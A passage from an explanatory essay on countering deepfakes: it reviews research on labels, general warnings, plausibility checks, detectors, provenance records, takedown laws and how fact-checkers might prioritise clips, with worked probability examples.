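A label should still help viewers after they have scrolled past the clip. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, 204 people, most of them young, watched about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, each captioned "actual video" or "Deepfake". Later in the same session, they saw the statements again and tried to recall the captions. They correctly recalled the captions for 93.8% of the fakes and 84.2% of the real clips.

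People who liked Biden did somewhat worse on the fakes. The researchers attribute this to people examining a message more carefully when they distrust the speaker. If so, labels would protect a politician least among supporters, whose good opinion matters most. But the evidence is weak. Liking Biden was linked to worse performance in an analysis that combined several predictors, but the difference in a direct comparison between people with different opinions of him could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Party made no clear difference.

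There is better evidence that people who found the fake statements believable performed worse, since the difference remained after the researchers took opinions of Biden into account. That would be bad for targets of plausible fakes, but it may be weak evidence about memory. In one fake, Biden wanted to make Washington, D.C. a state so that his party could hold power for 100 years. Anyone who had forgotten that video's caption could guess it. Guessing would help much less with another fake, in which he said that Americans should wear masks until at least 2023. Without an unlabelled group for comparison, we can't tell how much people remembered and how much they guessed.

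Opinions of Biden barely changed over the session, from 3.68 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale, so the labelled fakes didn't noticeably hurt him. But participants also watched many real clips of him, which may have offset some damage.

Working after two weeks is a harder test for a warning than working within one session. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) showed Americans 15 news headlines, including three false ones chosen because people in both parties found them broadly believable. Depending on the group, a warning that the story was made up appeared before the headline, directly under it, or on the next page. At the end of the session, the researchers reminded everyone that the flagged stories were false.

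The warnings initially reduced belief in the false headlines. Two weeks later, 418 participants rated the headlines again without warnings, and belief in the false ones had returned, especially when they suited the reader's politics. Putting the warning before the headline helped only slightly. The sleeper effect would explain why belief returned, since people may remember a story longer than the reason for rejecting it. Every participant had learned at some point that the stories were false, so the study can't show how much more people would have believed them after two weeks without any warning. The study also used text. If the fake were a memorable video, people might remember the warning longer, or they might remember the video longer.

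#### "AI-generated" does not mean "false"

Many platforms and laws rely on a weaker label, which discloses only that someone used AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested such a label on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article labeled as AI-generated. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

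In another experiment, 1,601 Americans read short AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody, although 92% of participants believed the label. This result is less alarming for fakes than it sounds, because a recording is evidence only if it is genuine, while an argument for paying athletes is just as good whoever wrote it.

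An "AI-generated" label indicates how content was made, but viewers need to know whether its claims are true. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which such labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but also made people doubt true claims with labelled AI images and accept false claims with human-made ones. A label on the advertisement in which an AI-generated James Talarico recites his own posts would be accurate, but voters would still not know whether he had written the words.

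Labels on some fakes can also make the unlabelled ones more convincing, which researchers call the *implied truth effect*. Part of this added trust is reasonable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are fake, and a platform correctly labels 70 of them. The odds that an unlabelled clip is genuine rise from 9:1 to 30:1. But the targets of the 30 missed fakes are worse off than if the platform had labelled nothing. If platforms depend on users to report suspicious clips, the missed fakes will mostly be those that fit what people expect.

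### General warnings and the trouble with "would they really say this?"

Someone has to identify a fake before it can be labeled, so governments and newsrooms often warn people about deepfakes in general instead. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested a warning that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

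In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a face-swapped version. On a seven-point scale, the warning made people 0.5 points more inclined to call the face-swapped video a deepfake and 0.73 points more inclined to call the real one a deepfake. It made them more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

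In their second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues showed 1,925 people genuine but surprising footage of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The participants knew his party. An accurate warning about deepfakes raised the share who wrongly thought the video was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. The warning also caused a 14.1-percentage-point drop in the share who correctly agreed that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

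There was no clip of Romney saying something typical, so we can't conclude that the warning did more harm because the clip was surprising. On the seven-point scale, the effect was smaller than for the unknown politician (0.26 points). People may have known more about Romney, or the essential-oils proposal may have sounded stranger.

Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning had a similar drawback. It lowered Carter's guilt rating after both the fake and the real confession, but it didn't make participants more likely to say the video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings.

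Advice to ask "would they really say this?" gives people something to check, and it works when the forger ignores the target's record, as with the radical right-wing speech in *They would never say anything like this!*. But the question only tests whether a statement is plausible. When a fake is plausible, the viewer answers yes and becomes more confident in the forgery.

The question can also make people count their expectations twice. A viewer who is 76% sure of the pensioner video has already combined a prior of 24% with the evidence. If this viewer then asks whether the man would say it and adjusts again for the same prior, their confidence ends up too low. The table shows the effect with R at 10.

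| Prior | Correct belief after the video | Belief after counting the prior twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 24% | 76% | 50% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The extra adjustment protects the pensions campaigner, who needed it least, and makes things slightly worse for the notorious snob. It would also protect the campaigner if the recording were real. The question would help a viewer who gave the video no thought the first time, because they would then use their prior once instead of not at all.

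Broader media literacy lessons have mixed results. In the study of Pelosi and Buma, tips on questioning sources and spotting fabricated news had almost no measurable effect. Barari and colleagues found that information about deepfakes and reminders to think about accuracy sometimes reduced the fakes' effects, but only somewhat.

Countermeasures may also make people more sceptical of accurate information. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all had this effect, although they also reduced false beliefs.

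Warnings about fake news don't seem to inevitably reduce trust in accurate news. *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions* tested messages in the Netherlands and Belgium that warned about fake news, pointed to reliable news, or did both. All of them made people more resistant to a false article without lowering trust in accurate news in general, and the combined message made accurate articles seem more accurate. Pointing people to reliable news may therefore prevent some of the distrust that warnings can cause. However, this experiment used written articles, and a video from a private dinner rarely comes with a reliable source to point to.

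### Evidence from the file

Some evidence doesn't depend on what people expect of the target. For example, a detector searches a recording for statistical traces of AI, so the target's reputation should not affect the result.

The detector described earlier catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. A flag is therefore 14 times as likely for a fake, so it divides the odds that the video is genuine by 14. A viewer who was 76% sure the video was genuine should drop to 18%, but one who was 99% sure should drop only to 88%. The detector's result doesn't depend on viewers' prior beliefs, but viewers do, and should, use those beliefs to interpret it. Persuading someone who was nearly certain therefore requires a much better detector.

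Detectors also perform poorly on fakes from unfamiliar generators, which Gazis and colleagues call the field's central open challenge. A detector learns the traces that existing systems leave, and new systems leave different ones. Platforms also compress and re-encode uploads, which alters the traces. Finally, someone has to run the detector, and people seldom do so when a clip seems in character for the person it shows.

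*Provenance records* show where a file came from and how it was edited. A camera or editing program attaches the record to the file as signed data, and a later reader can check that nobody has tampered with the record. As Gazis and colleagues put it, the question becomes "where did this come from?" rather than "does it look fake?".

A valid record can help confirm that footage is genuine. The victim of a fake, however, needs viewers to doubt a clip because it lacks a record, and they have little reason to do that unless records are common. Suppose no fakes carry a record. If 5% of genuine recordings do, a missing record lowers the odds that a clip is genuine by 5%. If 95% do, it lowers the odds by 95%, and the viewer who was 99% sure that the pensioner video was genuine should now be 83% sure.

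Provenance is most useful for material the target publishes. An election authority can sign every announcement and tell voters to ignore anything unsigned. A politician can release the signed original of a speech that someone has altered. Neither helps a man accused of saying or doing something at a private dinner, because there is no original to release.

The records have other weaknesses. Sending a clip through a chat app can strip its record. Someone can film a screen, or actors tearing up fake ballots, and get a valid record. A guest who secretly films a politician making a real insult may remove the record to stay anonymous. Once viewers expect records, the politician will point out that it is missing to cast doubt on the clip.

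### Removal and the law

Platforms can also remove a fake, which protects people who haven't seen it yet without having to persuade them that it is fake. Removal is the only measure here that clearly helps when the harm doesn't depend on people believing the fake. For example, labeling a sexual deepfake as fake does little to help a woman whose classmates are sharing it.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. According to a Federal Trade Commission notice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), platforms subject to the act must let people report these images and must remove them and any copies within 48 hours of a request. People can complain to the commission if a platform doesn't do this. In May 2026 the commission sent letters urging a dozen websites to comply.

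The victim still has to find and report the images, and most of the audience may have seen them within 48 hours. If a clip's new views halve every 12 hours, for example, it gets 94% of its total views in that time. The Pikesville recording spread within hours, and the Act would not have covered it because it was not an intimate image.

Congress may go further by creating a way to report AI deepfakes for removal. A bill to do this passed the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports. Some senators had raised concerns about free speech but thought the problems could be solved before a vote of the full Senate.

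American courts are a serious obstacle to laws about political fakes. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian laws on election deepfakes. One conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and the other violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. Even laws against sexual fakes can be vulnerable if they are too broad. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which digitally undress people in photographs, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the ban. Masnick (2026) condemns such tools in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* but argues that the law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

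The European Union relies more on disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act requires those who make deepfakes with AI to disclose that the content is artificial, and under the Act's original timetable this duty applied from August 2026. Honest advertisers will comply, but someone forging a recording to ruin a colleague won't. The Act's definition of a user also excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. Even when a deepfake is labeled, the label may only partly undo the damage.

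A law that punishes forgers might deter some of them regardless of the target's reputation. But the police have to find the forger first, and a court has to establish that the recording is fake, which takes far longer than the recording takes to spread.

### Where effort does most good

Fact-checkers and platforms can't examine everything, so they would do better to choose clips by how many people are watching and how much harm each would do if viewers believed it. They would also do well to check some clips that seem entirely in character, because their own expectations affect what looks suspicious to them. A newsroom that checks only the clips it finds hard to believe will catch the fake of the pensions campaigner but may well broadcast the one of the snob, much as Fox News did with the food-stamp videos.

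The choice also depends on who else will help. Suppose a team has time for only one clip. A fake of a senator would do 100 units of damage, but other journalists will prevent 80 anyway, and the team could prevent another 5. A fake of a head teacher would do 40 units, nobody else is looking into it, and the team could prevent 30. The team should choose the head teacher, even though the senator's fake is the bigger story. In Pikesville, the police took about three months to announce that the recording was fake. Someone in the target's position would probably benefit more from quick access to independent forensic experts, and a public statement from someone the community trusts, than from another national campaign about deepfakes.

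Well-known politicians with good reputations usually need less extra help, because viewers already doubt out-of-character fakes and reporters check them quickly. They need more in the days before an election, when the damage has no time to fade. Public distrust of video does little to protect politicians with bad reputations, and their denials persuade few people, so they have a stronger claim on fact-checkers' time than many people would like.

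Money spent on persuading viewers that a sexual deepfake isn't real is mostly wasted. Victims need fast removal, help finding copies, and schools and employers that don't punish them. For stereotyped groups, informing viewers matters more and removal helps little, because somebody can replace one deleted video of an invented food-stamp recipient with ten more. Newsrooms that correct such a video should also report how real recipients live, because proving it fake doesn't weaken the stereotype.

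Institutions can do much to prepare audiences before a fake appears. If an election authority shows voters what its envelopes look like before polling day, they can reject a fake without having to trust what the authority says afterwards. A bank can't easily prove in an hour that its money is safe, so its customers need to know about deposit insurance before the first rumour.
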